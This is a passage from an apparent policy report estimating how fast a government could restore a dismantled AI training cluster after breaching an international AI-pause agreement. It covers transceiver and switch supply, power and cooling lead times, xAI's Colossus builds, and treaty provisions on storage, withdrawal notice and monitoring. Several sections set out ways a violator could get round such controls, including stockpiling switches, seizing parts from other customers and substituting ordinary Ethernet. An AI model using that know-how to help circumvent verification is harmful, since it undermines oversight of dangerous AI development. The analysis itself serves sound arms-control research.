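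Semafor reported that xAI first ran all 100,000 chips at once in late September, weeks after Musk's announcement, so training on day 19 presumably used only some of them. Some accounts overstate what was finished in those 19 days. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, for example, relays a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the entire machine was set up in that time.

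*How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI started with an abandoned Electrolux factory that had plenty of floor space and 15 megawatts of power. Builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new site. The factory had no chips, no network and far too little electricity and cooling, so the 122 days cover far more work than reconnecting chips that are already running. The 19 days are closer to the time a violator would need, but they may understate how long the network takes to build, because xAI's racks arrived as standard blocks and technicians could have laid much of the fibre before the first one came.

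xAI then doubled the site to about 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Buntz describes mismatched firmware, tangled network cables, and engineers who unplugged cables one after another to see whether the system became stable. By September 2025 the site also had about 30,000 newer GB200 chips. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, called it the largest fully working single cluster, leaving aside Google's, which trains across several sites.

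Builders of the other giant sites of 2025 and 2026 do not seem to have published how long the network alone took to build. Colossus is still the best evidence, though most of its figures come from xAI and its supplier. Together with the labor estimate, it suggests that a practised crew with every part at hand could have part of a site ready for a first run in about three weeks, and the full site ready in one to two months.

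### Stored, in stock or not yet made

Those times apply when the parts are in a nearby warehouse. Trucks could bring them back in days, and engineers would already know how the equipment behaves. If inspectors had mixed up the parts or removed the labels, sorting them might take another week or two.

If the parts had been destroyed, the violator would first look for replacements already in stock. Nobody seems to publish figures on stocks of fast transceivers, but they are probably low in 2026. *直击光博会* (李, 2026) reports that companies at a September trade fair in Shenzhen said some of their orders and capacity were booked into 2027.

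However, a single cluster would need only a small share of world output. The market researcher TrendForce expects shipments of 92 million optical transceivers in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023, according to Electronics360. That is about 250,000 a day, so the 400,000 to 600,000 needed for one cluster are roughly two days of output. Yole Group expects about 150 million of the fastest types, 800 Gb/s and above, in 2026 and 2027. If that is a two-year total, one cluster would use two or three days' worth. A government that could seize shipments meant for other customers might get enough transceivers for a cluster in a few weeks.

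Rebuilding everything at once would be much harder. Ten gigawatts of Vera Rubin racks hold about 2.6 million chips and would need 10 to 15 million transceivers, or 40 to 60 days of TrendForce's worldwide figure. Other countries would probably be rebuilding too and would want the same parts.

Ordinary customers wait a long time for new networking equipment. In November 2026 the network operator RETN said that typical lead times for optical networking equipment had grown from about three months to between 12 and 15 months, and that some orders took 18 months or longer, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). RETN buys equipment for long-distance networks, which differs somewhat from what a cluster uses. But telecom companies now compete directly with AI data centers for chips and other components, according to CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月*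 (2026), which reports on the same study.

Lasers are the part in shortest supply. Every optical transceiver needs at least one, and fast transceivers use lasers made from indium phosphide, a brittle material that few factories can process. In 2026, Lumentum, one of the largest makers, was shipping over 30 percent less than its customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Its rival Coherent had orders stretching into 2028. Nvidia invested $2 billion in each company and secured access to future capacity. DRAMeXchange reports that Nvidia's capacity reservations had pushed lead times for one important type, the electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), beyond 2027.

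Forecasters disagree about how long the shortage will last. Lumentum's chief executive expects it to be worse than the one in memory chips, but Lumentum profits from scarcity. LightCounting, a research firm, predicted in April that the shortage would be over by the end of 2026. That looks too optimistic given RETN's November figures.

The shortage here also comes from the size of the boom. TrendForce puts the industry's capacity for the two main laser types at 50.7 million a month in 2026 (reported in Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*, 2026). Even with eight lasers in every transceiver, one cluster would need 3.2 to 4.8 million, or two to three days of full production.

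There seems to be no public count of the switch chips made each year. Most fast transceivers plug into a switch, so switch production has to roughly keep pace with transceiver production, and one cluster's 4,700 to 7,800 switches must be a similarly small share of annual output. Broadcom and Nvidia are the main suppliers. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip can handle 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as the switches in OpenAI's design. TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold more data-center Ethernet switches by revenue than any other company in early 2026.

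A government with first claim on working factories would wait less than 15 months, and three to six months seems a reasonable guess for parts made from scratch. Unless it could take finished chips from somebody else, it would still have to wait for manufacturing, packaging and testing, which usually take several months for advanced designs.

Today's lead times would change under an agreement, though. If nobody were building large clusters, demand for fast optics would collapse, and warehouses might fill with unsold parts in the first year. Later, manufacturers would close production lines or convert them to other products, and a violator might then wait longer for parts than anyone does now. The length of that wait would depend on the agreement's provisions for suppliers.

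### Would China or the United States recover first?

Chinese companies are strongest in assembling transceivers. TrendForce estimates that they hold about 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026, according to I-Connect007. Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, which mostly serve North American customers, account for 46 percentage points of that. TrendForce thinks American buyers would struggle to replace them in the short term.

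In 2025, China also refined about 69 percent of the world's new indium, one of the raw materials. China requires export permits, and Tom's Hardware reports that one Chinese maker of indium phosphide wafers could not ship abroad until it received them.

China, in turn, depends on foreign companies for the most advanced components. The American companies Lumentum and Broadcom and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric have about 72 percent of the market for EMLs. A technician at the Shenzhen fair told 李 that Broadcom and Marvell, both American, were ahead in the signal-processing chips inside fast transceivers. Foreign companies also sold about 84 percent of the optical test instruments bought in China in 2024, although existing instruments would keep working if supply were cut off. American companies design the leading switch chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan.

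If the United States and China lost access to each other's parts, the United States would be short of assembly lines and China would be short of switch chips, signal processors and some lasers. These different shortages probably wouldn't lead to very different recovery times for one or two clusters. If shipments followed TrendForce's capacity shares, companies outside China would still make about 40 million transceivers a year, enough for a 100,000-chip cluster every four to six days. Some Chinese-owned factories are also abroad, and Beijing might not control their output.

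China's gap is harder to measure, but China has more ways around it. A few thousand switches would fit in a modest number of trucks, so a government could stockpile them before breaking the agreement. It could also take them from ordinary data centers. Chinese manufacturers are also working on linear-drive transceivers, which do some or all of their work without the signal-processing chip. Huawei designs its own switches, and older or slower models would work for part of the network.

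If both countries tried to rebuild dozens of clusters at once, China could probably assemble transceivers faster as long as its stocks of foreign chips lasted. The United States could get switches faster but might have to wait for transceivers. There is too little public information on stocks to say which shortage would last longer. In August 2026 the US government was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese transceivers, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). A ban might make transceivers scarcer in the United States at first, but it should make American supply more independent in the long run.

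### Making do with ordinary equipment

A violator may be able to use ordinary Ethernet switches in place of the original network. TechRepublic reports that Ethernet already accounts for about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters, and the Broadcom-based switches used there are much the same as those in ordinary cloud data centers. Patel and Nishball note that operators of Broadcom-based switches can mix transceivers and copper cables from any vendor, whereas Nvidia's equipment may accept only those that Nvidia has approved.

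Nvidia says that standard Ethernet achieves only 60 percent of its theoretical throughput in a large cluster, against 95 percent for its own version, but it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Even if its figures are right, each exchange of data would take about 1.6 times as long on standard Ethernet, and developers could reduce the effect of the delay by running computations during the exchange.

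The loss is much greater with the basic network cards and software that cloud servers use for everyday traffic. *InfiniBand vs Ethernet for Multi-Node LLM Fine-Tuning* reports tests on Azure servers with eight H100s each. The servers exchanged 392 GB/s over InfiniBand, but 3.19 GB/s over one Ethernet card with standard internet protocols. Training on several servers was 26 to 28 times slower over Ethernet for a model with 7 billion weights, 38 to 45 times slower for one with 72 billion, and 56 to 57 times slower for Mixtral.

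Those numbers probably overstate the slowdown for a violator whose pods were intact. The test split each model across all the servers, which had to exchange weights at every layer, whereas the violator would keep that traffic inside the pods and send only gradients over the slow cards. The sixteen servers of a 128-chip pod could together send about 51 GB/s. At that rate, exchanging the 812 GB gradient of Llama 3.1 405B takes 16 seconds, compared with the 6.2 seconds that Scher and Thiergart calculated for a full training step. If the computing overlapped with the exchange, training would be about 2.6 times slower, and a run of a little over two months would take nearly six. The cards could in theory carry three times as much data as they did in the test, so better software might remove most of the remaining slowdown.

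This small network would also be quick to build. Connecting 12,500 servers with one 100 Gb/s port each, through two layers of 512-port switches, would take about 75 switches and 25,000 links, instead of 4,700 switches and 200,000 links. The 500 technicians from the earlier estimate could connect it in two or three days. At Colossus, each server has eight 400 Gb/s network cards that serve its chips, plus a ninth. If an operator rebuilt only the network for the ninth cards, with about 300 switches, a pod could exchange Llama's gradients in about a second.

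The same Ethernet would slow training more with newer chips and larger models. But the calculation shows that a determined developer needs little of the original network. If an agreement removed 200,000 fast links but left an ordinary Ethernet network running without a cap, the developer could recover within days.

Telecom equipment is a poorer substitute because it is built to send a lot of data over long distances through a few ports, while a cluster needs thousands of ports over short distances. It would be more useful for joining buildings or separate sites. A government could also take the chips and lasers meant for telecom equipment.

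## How quickly could power and cooling be rebuilt?

If the power and cooling equipment were stored nearby, a government could probably reinstall it within a month or two. Finding replacement equipment for a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably take three to eight months, although ordinary buyers now wait two to five years for large transformers and gas turbines. These estimates are based mainly on how fast companies have built new sites, because there is no published plan for such a removal.

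### From the power line to the chip and back out

Large transformers in a site's substation lower the voltage. Switchgear (cabinets of heavy circuit breakers) then divides the supply among the buildings and cuts off any circuit that develops a fault. Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage again. The power then goes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load for a few minutes if the grid fails, until diesel generators start. Distribution units feed the racks, where power supplies convert the current to the form that chips use.

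Racks have become much harder to supply with power. Nvidia's racks from 2020 needed about 13 kilowatts, while its Blackwell racks need 130, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026).

In the newest servers, a cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits on each chip and absorbs its heat. Pumps push the warm liquid to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate water loop. That loop carries the heat outdoors to chillers, which work like very large refrigerators; cooling towers, which evaporate water; or dry coolers, which blow air across pipes. Older servers use fans and air handlers instead of cold plates.

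Manufacturers sell standard models of most of this equipment, including chillers, pumps, batteries, UPS units and generators, and they assemble switchgear from standard cabinets. Large substation transformers are the main exception, because manufacturers design them for the voltage and layout of a particular site. One can weigh more than a hundred tonnes. A cold plate fits only one server design, but it would normally stay on any server still in use.

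Batteries at AI sites also smooth out swings in power demand. Thousands of chips working on one training run start and stop computing together, so their power demand changes abruptly. The IEA cites a block of training servers that went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, while a typical small gas turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output. Storage may therefore be the one part of the power system that training needs more than inference does. Removing it would only inconvenience developers, though, because they can smooth the load by running pointless calculations on idle chips, which uses some extra electricity.

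### Reconnecting is not the same as connecting

A new grid connection may take five to ten years in many places, according to the IEA. Most of that time goes to queues, studies of what the local grid can carry, and building new lines and power plants. A site that has lost its transformers and chillers still has its power line, land, foundations and finished studies, so the owner has to replace equipment but the grid company may not have to build anything.

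That advantage would fade if the grid company gave the freed capacity to another customer. By January 2026, large customers in Texas had asked for more than 230 gigawatts of connections, nearly three times the state's record peak demand, so another customer there would probably take the capacity quickly. A government could then take it back only by cutting off that customer.

If the old equipment were stored in a warehouse, a crew would set the transformers back on their foundations, refill them with insulating oil and test them, which usually takes several weeks. Other crews could reinstall the chillers and switchgear at the same time.

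A fire in France gives a rough idea of how fast engineers can restore power. In March 2021 it destroyed one of the cloud company OVHcloud's buildings in Strasbourg and left undamaged buildings beside it without power. Its founder, Octave Klaba, announced that engineers would rebuild the 20,000-volt supply for one of the undamaged buildings, and they began restarting its servers within about two weeks. But that building was far smaller than an AI cluster.

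The Colossus site in Memphis is a better comparison for cooling, because its owner replaced the whole system while the chips were in use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) tracks the work in satellite images. Its entry for 22 July 2025 records no replacement work. By the next entry, for 17 September, workers had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and were adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power (what the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling) had fallen from 340 to 268 megawatts, but it was back at 340 by 7 November. By February 2026 all the old chillers were disconnected or gone. The swap therefore probably took less than seven months, and the site seems never to have lost more than about a fifth of its capacity.

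### What an ordinary buyer waits for

The table shows recent wait times for new orders. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* covers grid equipment in the second quarter of 2025. Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026) uses a construction consultancy's market data and a survey of suppliers.

| Equipment | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Substation power transformers, 2025 | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
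| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid, 2025 | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Switchgear, 2025 | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie |
| Most switchgear and UPS units, Americas, 2026 | Low 30s to 40 weeks | Linesight |
| Large backup generators, Americas, 2026 | 100 to 105 weeks | Linesight |
| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers, worldwide, 2026 | 20 to 43 weeks | Linesight |
| Gas turbines, 2026 | About 5 years | IEA |

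Other estimates vary, partly because "transformer" covers everything from a box beside a building to a machine the size of a house. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives waits of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. An industry survey in IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* found waits of up to four years for large ones, twice as long as in 2021. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* gives waits of up to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear in North America, about double Linesight's figure. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that some switchgear makers have sold nearly everything they can build through 2028.

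Turbine makers also report long waits for new customers. GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations by the summer of 2026, with delivery slots now in 2031, according to Jaffe (2026). Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive described order books filled through 2030.

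These waits are time spent in a queue, and a government can go to the front of it. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of gas equipment in the second quarter of 2026 (Turbomachinery International, 2026). Based on Bernstein's rack count for a one-gigawatt site, 100,000 Vera Rubin chips need about 390 megawatts, including cooling. Companies that generate their own power usually install 30 to 70 percent more than they need, to cover breakdowns, so the total is 510 to 660 megawatts. At its second-quarter rate, GE Vernova ships that much in 15 to 20 days. Transformer supply looks similar, as Rystad expects factories with nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of new capacity to open in 2026 (one gigavolt-ampere can carry roughly a gigawatt). If that is yearly output, about one day's output from the new factories could supply one cluster, although each transformer still takes months to design, build and test.

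A violator could also rebuild with less equipment than a commercial data center uses. Commercial data centers buy spare turbines and diesel generators because they aim to run at least 99.999 percent of the time. A training run can tolerate interruptions much better, because developers regularly save a copy of the model and can restart from the last one. So a government trying to rebuild quickly could leave out the backup generators, which have one of the longest waits in the table.

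In one respect, waiting would help a violator less with power equipment than with network parts. Demand for fast optics might collapse if nobody were building large clusters, but most buyers of power equipment have nothing to do with AI. Of the 54 gigawatts of gas turbines that American buyers ordered in 2025, IEA could link only about 10 percent directly to data centers. Another 24 gigawatts went to states with a large or fast-growing data-center load, so the true share is probably higher. But buyers outside the United States, who placed nearly 60 percent of the world's orders, mostly wanted turbines for other reasons. An AI slowdown would therefore probably not end the queues for turbines or leave a surplus of unsold ones.

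### How builders get round the shortages

Some companies have not waited out the official lead times. Musk's company xAI built both of its Memphis sites much faster than those times would allow. The dates below come from Epoch AI for the first site and from its *Colossus 2* (2026) for the second.

| Site | Date | Days from the start | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 0 | Construction starts |
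| | 11 August 2024 | 109 | 35 MW |
| | 2 September 2024 | 131 | 139 MW |
| | 17 February 2025 | 299 | 278 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 0 | Land clearing starts |
| | 19 October 2025 | 233 | 239 MW |
| | 6 April 2026 | 402 | 490 MW |
| | 15 June 2026 | 472 | 946 MW |

Many of the dates come from satellite images or company statements, so the equipment may have been ready somewhat earlier. The starting dates may also make xAI look faster than it was. Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article, says a buyer acquired the Memphis factory in December 2023, which would have left months for planning and ordering before construction began.

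The building at the first site already existed, but its grid supply was only 8 megawatts according to the newsletter, or 15 according to Buntz. xAI therefore brought in gas turbines on trailers. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, counts 35 turbines at the peak. IEA puts their combined capacity at more than 400 megawatts. xAI also built its own substation in 97 days for $24 million, according to Infrastructure Research. Buyers wait more than two years on average for a substation transformer, so xAI presumably found transformers that were in stock or that another customer had ordered. The regional power authority's board approved a 150-megawatt supply in November 2024, after the first chips were running.

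Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview described it. Its electricity came from turbines on the grounds of an old power plant across the state line in Mississippi. Satellite images from mid-May 2026 showed about 59 of them, some trailer-mounted and some semi-permanent, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. For cooling, xAI had installed 121 air-cooled chillers by September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. At that ratio of 1.65 megawatts per chiller, the 150 megawatts of computing equipment in a 100,000-chip H100 cluster would need about 90 chillers, some of which could be rented. Trane (2026), an American manufacturer, advertises rental chillers of up to 2 megawatts each to data centers, though its brochure doesn't list its fleet size.

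The first stage of Colossus 2 is the most useful precedent, because it served about 110,000 recent chips (GB200s) and took less than eight months. Other companies needed about 15 months to build comparable clusters, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) describes Meta's Ohio site as a patchwork of weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary buildings, which had reached 471 megawatts of IT power by October 2026. Meta also wants its own gas-fired power there, which Cleanview puts at 60 generating units with a combined 400 megawatts, plus about 173 megawatts of batteries. Ohio regulators approved the first 200 megawatts of generation in June 2025, and Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* gives the third quarter of 2026 as the target for finishing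 it. So even a builder that waited for a permit expected to have this power about 15 months after approval.

Permits explain much of the difference. Mississippi exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, and the civil rights group NAACP and two environmental groups sued xAI for running them without permits. When the NAACP asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A government that had decided to break an international agreement would be unlikely to let its own air-quality rules delay it. Even in ordinary projects, construction, permits and fuel often cause more delay than the turbines do, according to GE Vernova's chief executive in Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*.

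A stripped site would also start with its racks and most of its pipes and cables in place. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a new building needs 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, including the time to install the racks and the network. But xAI had skilled contractors, a famous customer's purchasing power and an active rental market. Mobile turbines may be much scarcer if several governments want them in the same month.

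### The United States and China

Both China and the United States have enough generating capacity for one cluster, so the difficulty is getting the power to a particular site. By official statistics, China had about 3,350 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and its demand peaked at about 1,500 gigawatts in July 2025. The United States had about 1,200 gigawatts and a peak of about 760 the same month. Wind and solar plants, which make up a large part of the Chinese total, cannot run on demand. Without them, China had roughly 430 gigawatts more than its peak and the United States roughly 190. Some of that margin covers breakdowns, maintenance and dry years for hydropower, but a 390-megawatt cluster would use only about 0.2% of even the US margin.

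China has the stronger position in equipment. According to the IEA, it has about 99 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the usual type for large storage. It also supplies 99 percent of refined gallium and about half of silicon carbide parts, both used in the power conversion electronics at newer sites. Linesight reports that standard electrical equipment arrives somewhat faster in Asia and the Gulf states than in other regions, which it attributes to local factories. Its figures cover the whole region, so they may understate China's advantage.

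The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers and has only one domestic producer of the special steel they need, according to Awesome Capital's blog post *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026). Wood Mackenzie estimates that American supply of power transformers fell 30 percent short of demand in 2025, Power Magazine reports. Rystad expects the United States to lead the expansion of transformer factories in 2026, which should help.

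American builders have the advantage in temporary power because they have cheap gas, two major turbine makers in GE Vernova and Caterpillar, and recent practice. Nearly all the world's projects to power data centers with on-site gas are in the United States, and Cleanview expects 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts of this capacity to be operating by the end of 2026. Chinese authorities would more likely order the state-owned grid companies to reconnect a site and take transformers from other projects. That might well be faster than hauling in turbines, and China could do it without importing much. The two countries would probably take similar amounts of time to restore one or two clusters. If both tried to restore dozens, China could get transformers and batteries more easily.

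### Could a violator take the equipment from somewhere else?

The main objection to removing power and cooling equipment is that factories, hospitals, cities and ordinary data centers all use the same kinds of transformers and chillers. No agreement could remove them everywhere, so a violator could always take them from other sites.

The quantities support the objection. The world's large commercial data centers have a total capacity of around 80 gigawatts, based on IEA's description of the 160 gigawatts that data centers had requested from Texas's grid operator as twice that total. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks account for 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. Even if inspectors stripped all of them, some 60 gigawatts of substations, UPS units and chillers would remain at other data centers, and a 390-megawatt cluster needs less than 1 percent of that. The owners might barely notice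 a modest diversion, because the largest operators use only about 75 percent of their grid capacity on average, and companies that rent out space use 57 percent.

Moving the equipment is harder than those percentages suggest. A substation transformer may be useless at a site with a different voltage, and moving one takes special trucks and careful planning. Ordinary data centers also have few of the coolant distribution units that the newest racks need. But a government could choose a site where the voltage matches, or move the chips to sites that already have power, since even small sites can run them. It could also use the sites that remained open for inference, which would already have everything the chips need.

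Turbine supply matters more if a country wants to restore all its clusters. Replacing the 20.4 gigawatts with on-site gas power and the usual spare capacity would take 27 to 35 gigawatts of turbines. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 gigawatts a year in total, so producing that many would take five to eight months even if they supplied no one else. Diverting so much equipment from hospitals, factories and the public grid would be unpopular at home and hard to hide.

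The best argument for removing power and cooling is that other governments could see them being rebuilt and might have several months to respond. Technicians can reconnect fibre inside a closed building, but substations, chillers and turbines stand outdoors. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and where it could compare an estimate with another figure, the two were within a factor of 1.5. But inspectors or cameras on site could give a similar warning without removing $5 billion of equipment per gigawatt and shutting down whatever the chips were doing for users. Removing power and cooling makes more sense as a backup for sites where a government refuses inspectors, or for sites that nobody intends to use again, than as the usual way to restrain a cluster.

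## How long would full recovery take, and could it be made longer?

A government that stored its network equipment at home could probably get a 100,000-chip cluster working again in one to two months. It would need perhaps two to eight months if it had destroyed the network, and four to ten if it had also given up power and cooling. Training a large model would then take another two to four months. Storing the removed parts abroad would probably slow a violator more than it would slow an approved restart, but would not give other countries years of warning.

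### A simple model

Different crews can make different repairs at the same time. One can look for transceivers while another rebuilds the substation, and the cluster has to wait for whichever takes longer. That gives two sums:

- Recovery time = the longest of the parallel repairs + installation and testing
- Breakout time = recovery time + the training run

Full recovery takes as long as the longest repair, so slowing a shorter repair doesn't delay recovery unless it becomes the longest. If replacing the transformers takes eight months, recovery takes eight months whether replacing the transceivers takes one month or six.

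The table applies the model to one cluster of 100,000 chips, using the repair times from the last two sections.

| | Network stored at home | Network destroyed | Network, power and cooling removed, chips dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting network parts | 3 to 14 days | 3 weeks to 6 months | 3 weeks to 6 months |
| Replacing power and cooling | Not needed | Not needed | 3 to 8 months |
| Bringing back the chips | Not needed | Not needed | 1 to 2 months |
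| Installation and testing | 1 to 1.5 months | 1 to 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| **Recovery time** | **1 to 2 months** | **2 to 8 months** | **4 to 10 months** |
| Training run | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 months | 2 to 4 months |
| **Breakout time** | **3 to 6 months** | **4 to 12 months** | **6 to 14 months** |

These ranges depend on several assumptions:

- The government rebuilds only one cluster and can take parts ahead of other customers. An ordinary buyer might wait 12 to 18 months for network equipment alone.
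- It has no secret stockpile. With one, the second case would become much like the first.
- It has about 500 trained technicians, and nobody interferes with their work.
- The chips still have their network cards, and the building is intact.
- In the third case, other users have taken the power and cooling equipment, but the site keeps its land and grid connection.
- The dispersed chips are still in the country. One to two months to bring them back is a guess, but 100,000 chips fill only about 1,400 of the newest racks, or 140 truckloads at ten racks each.
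- The training run takes two to four months. In three months, 100,000 H100s could do about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 20 times what GPT-4 needed.

Some of these estimates may be too high. In the first case, developers could start training on part of the cluster after about three weeks, while technicians were still connecting the rest. A violator could also build a small network from ordinary Ethernet switches within days. By the earlier estimate for H100s, training on such a network would take about 2.6 times as long, so a run of two to four months would take five to ten. Breakout in the second case would then take at most about ten or eleven months, however scarce the original parts were. To prevent this workaround, the agreement would have to remove or cap the ordinary network too.

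Recovery could also be slower if several countries wanted the same parts at once, or if the pause lasted five or ten years, because many of the engineers who knew how to build such clusters would have moved to other work.

The training run would probably get shorter during a pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace, a three-month run would shrink to one month after a year and to ten days after two. Recovery would then take up most of the breakout time. This is one reason they want the agreement to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training.

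### How much warning would other countries need?

A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the proposal sets a minimum of two to three years. AI progress is hard to predict because each generation of models helps build the next, so the true time could be much shorter than estimated. The three-year target is meant to give slow-moving governments at least one year to react.

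All three cases take less than two years, and only the slowest outcomes in the third take more than one. But the table covers only the time to finish one large training run. The proposal uses a later endpoint, when AI can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. A violator that started with weak models might need several runs and a lot of research to get that far.

The proposal therefore relies mostly on other measures, such as deleting the most capable existing models and limiting how many chips anyone can hold. Removing networks could add a few months, but the rest of the two or three years would have to come from keeping the permitted models well below the dangerous level.

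The warning needed also depends on how quickly others could respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival that is six months behind. If the rival secretly resumes development, the leader has to notice and restart before the rival catches up. In the paper's example, which uses illustrative figures, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause. That is longer than the six-month gap because most of the rival's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and fewer of these are left to copy as the gap closes.

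The leader's safety margin shrinks even if both countries obey the rules, because they keep adding chips. If computing capacity doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the rival would need 8.6 months to catch up after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. A rival with as much computing capacity as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

In Gan's main example, both countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating until about month 19. If the leader needed one month to restart, they would be willing to do so only until about month 15, and if it needed two months, until about month 11. A recovery time of one to two months could therefore eliminate much of the period in which the agreement works.

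However, Gan assumes that the violator can start at once. If both countries had removed their networks, the violator would have to rebuild too. With that change, the leader can stay ahead only if:

detection time < catch-up time + violator's recovery time − leader's recovery time

If both countries need the same time to rebuild, slow recovery gives the leader no extra time to restart its own programme. It can still help because inspectors may see the rebuilding before any training starts, and other governments can impose sanctions without rebuilding anything.

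Deterring a violation also takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of Gan's pause would give inspectors only a 32 percent chance of discovering a secret programme within 12 months. By the same formula, a 90 percent chance would require about six times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for.

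### An easy restart is also an easy exit

Scher and Thiergart point out that easily lifted limits help a state that quits the agreement as much as one with approval to restart. Such limits are also easy to adjust when training methods change.

Removing the equipment slows a permitted restart as well as one that violates the agreement, because technicians need as long to install a switch with everyone's approval as without it.

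Storing the removed parts in a third country, which would return them only when all the parties agree, would delay most violators more than it would delay an approved restart. Shipping might take two to four weeks, so an approved restart would take about six to ten weeks in all. A violator would have to find new parts, as if it had destroyed its network, and would need two to eight months. The ranges overlap because a government that seized finished transceivers from factories could restart quickly.

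Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that countries give four months' notice before lawfully withdrawing from an agreement. A country outside the agreement might start building a frontier data center, and members would need time to stay ahead of it. The fastest such site so far took about four months to build.

That four-month notice period makes sense if members can start training as soon as it ends. But members that had removed their networks would still have to rebuild them afterward. They would need five to six months in total if they had stored the parts at home, or six to twelve if they had destroyed the network, so the outsider might overtake them. Members could avoid this delay by rebuilding during the notice period, but then a country planning a breakout could do most of its preparation legally.

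According to Finke, New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months' notice to withdraw, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Scher and colleagues propose requiring 12 months' notice and removing chip clusters from the country that leaves. These terms would protect the remaining members much better, but a major power might refuse to join under them.

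### What would make recovery slower?

Destroying the network equipment instead of storing it domestically would add roughly one to six months to recovery for a government that could take parts from factories. A country that had to import parts and wait its turn might need more than an extra year. Destruction would delay the United States and China least because they have the strongest suppliers, even though they are the countries that most need restraining. It would also keep honest countries from restarting quickly if they later wanted to.

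Storing the parts in a guarded warehouse at home offers little protection if the government decides to seize them. If a transceiver weighs about 100 grams, 600,000 of them weigh 60 tonnes, so a few trucks could carry them away. Joint guards and seals would alert the other countries but probably wouldn't prevent the removal. Storage abroad is safer, provided the host can resist pressure from both the United States and China. The two countries could also store each other's parts, though each would worry that the other might refuse to return them once a restart is approved.

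Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, goes much further. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it as putting nearly all American data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's in Canada. Each side's chips would work only while the rival kept sending encrypted messages allowing them to. If one side cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

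Forethought doubts that a government would do this, because it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. Storing network parts abroad requires much less resolve, since the host country only has to keep the warehouse locked. But it offers much less protection, because the violator still has its chips and can look for parts elsewhere.

Limits on the production of network parts would have to be extreme to delay recovery much. To make a violator who took the world's entire output wait a year for the 600,000 transceivers in one large cluster, an agreement would have to cut production to about 600,000 a year, 0.7 percent of the total expected for 2026. Telephone networks and ordinary data centers could not function normally with so few.

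Limiting the production of AI chips makes more sense. It would stop governments from adding chips that make the next training run faster, though it would not slow the repairs. In Gan's model, the time available to respond shrinks because computing capacity keeps growing. Forethought has the same worry about Plan A, which lets computing grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It calculates that if Plan A collapsed in 2033, AI systems able to improve their successors could do so 25 times faster than they would have without the extra chips, or about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040.

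Chip factories are also harder to replace than transceiver factories. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, reports that chip production already limits how fast companies can expand their computing capacity, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to recover. No action against the network alone would delay recovery nearly as long, but Scher and colleagues rejected dismantling the chips and supply chain because they wanted to keep existing AI in use.

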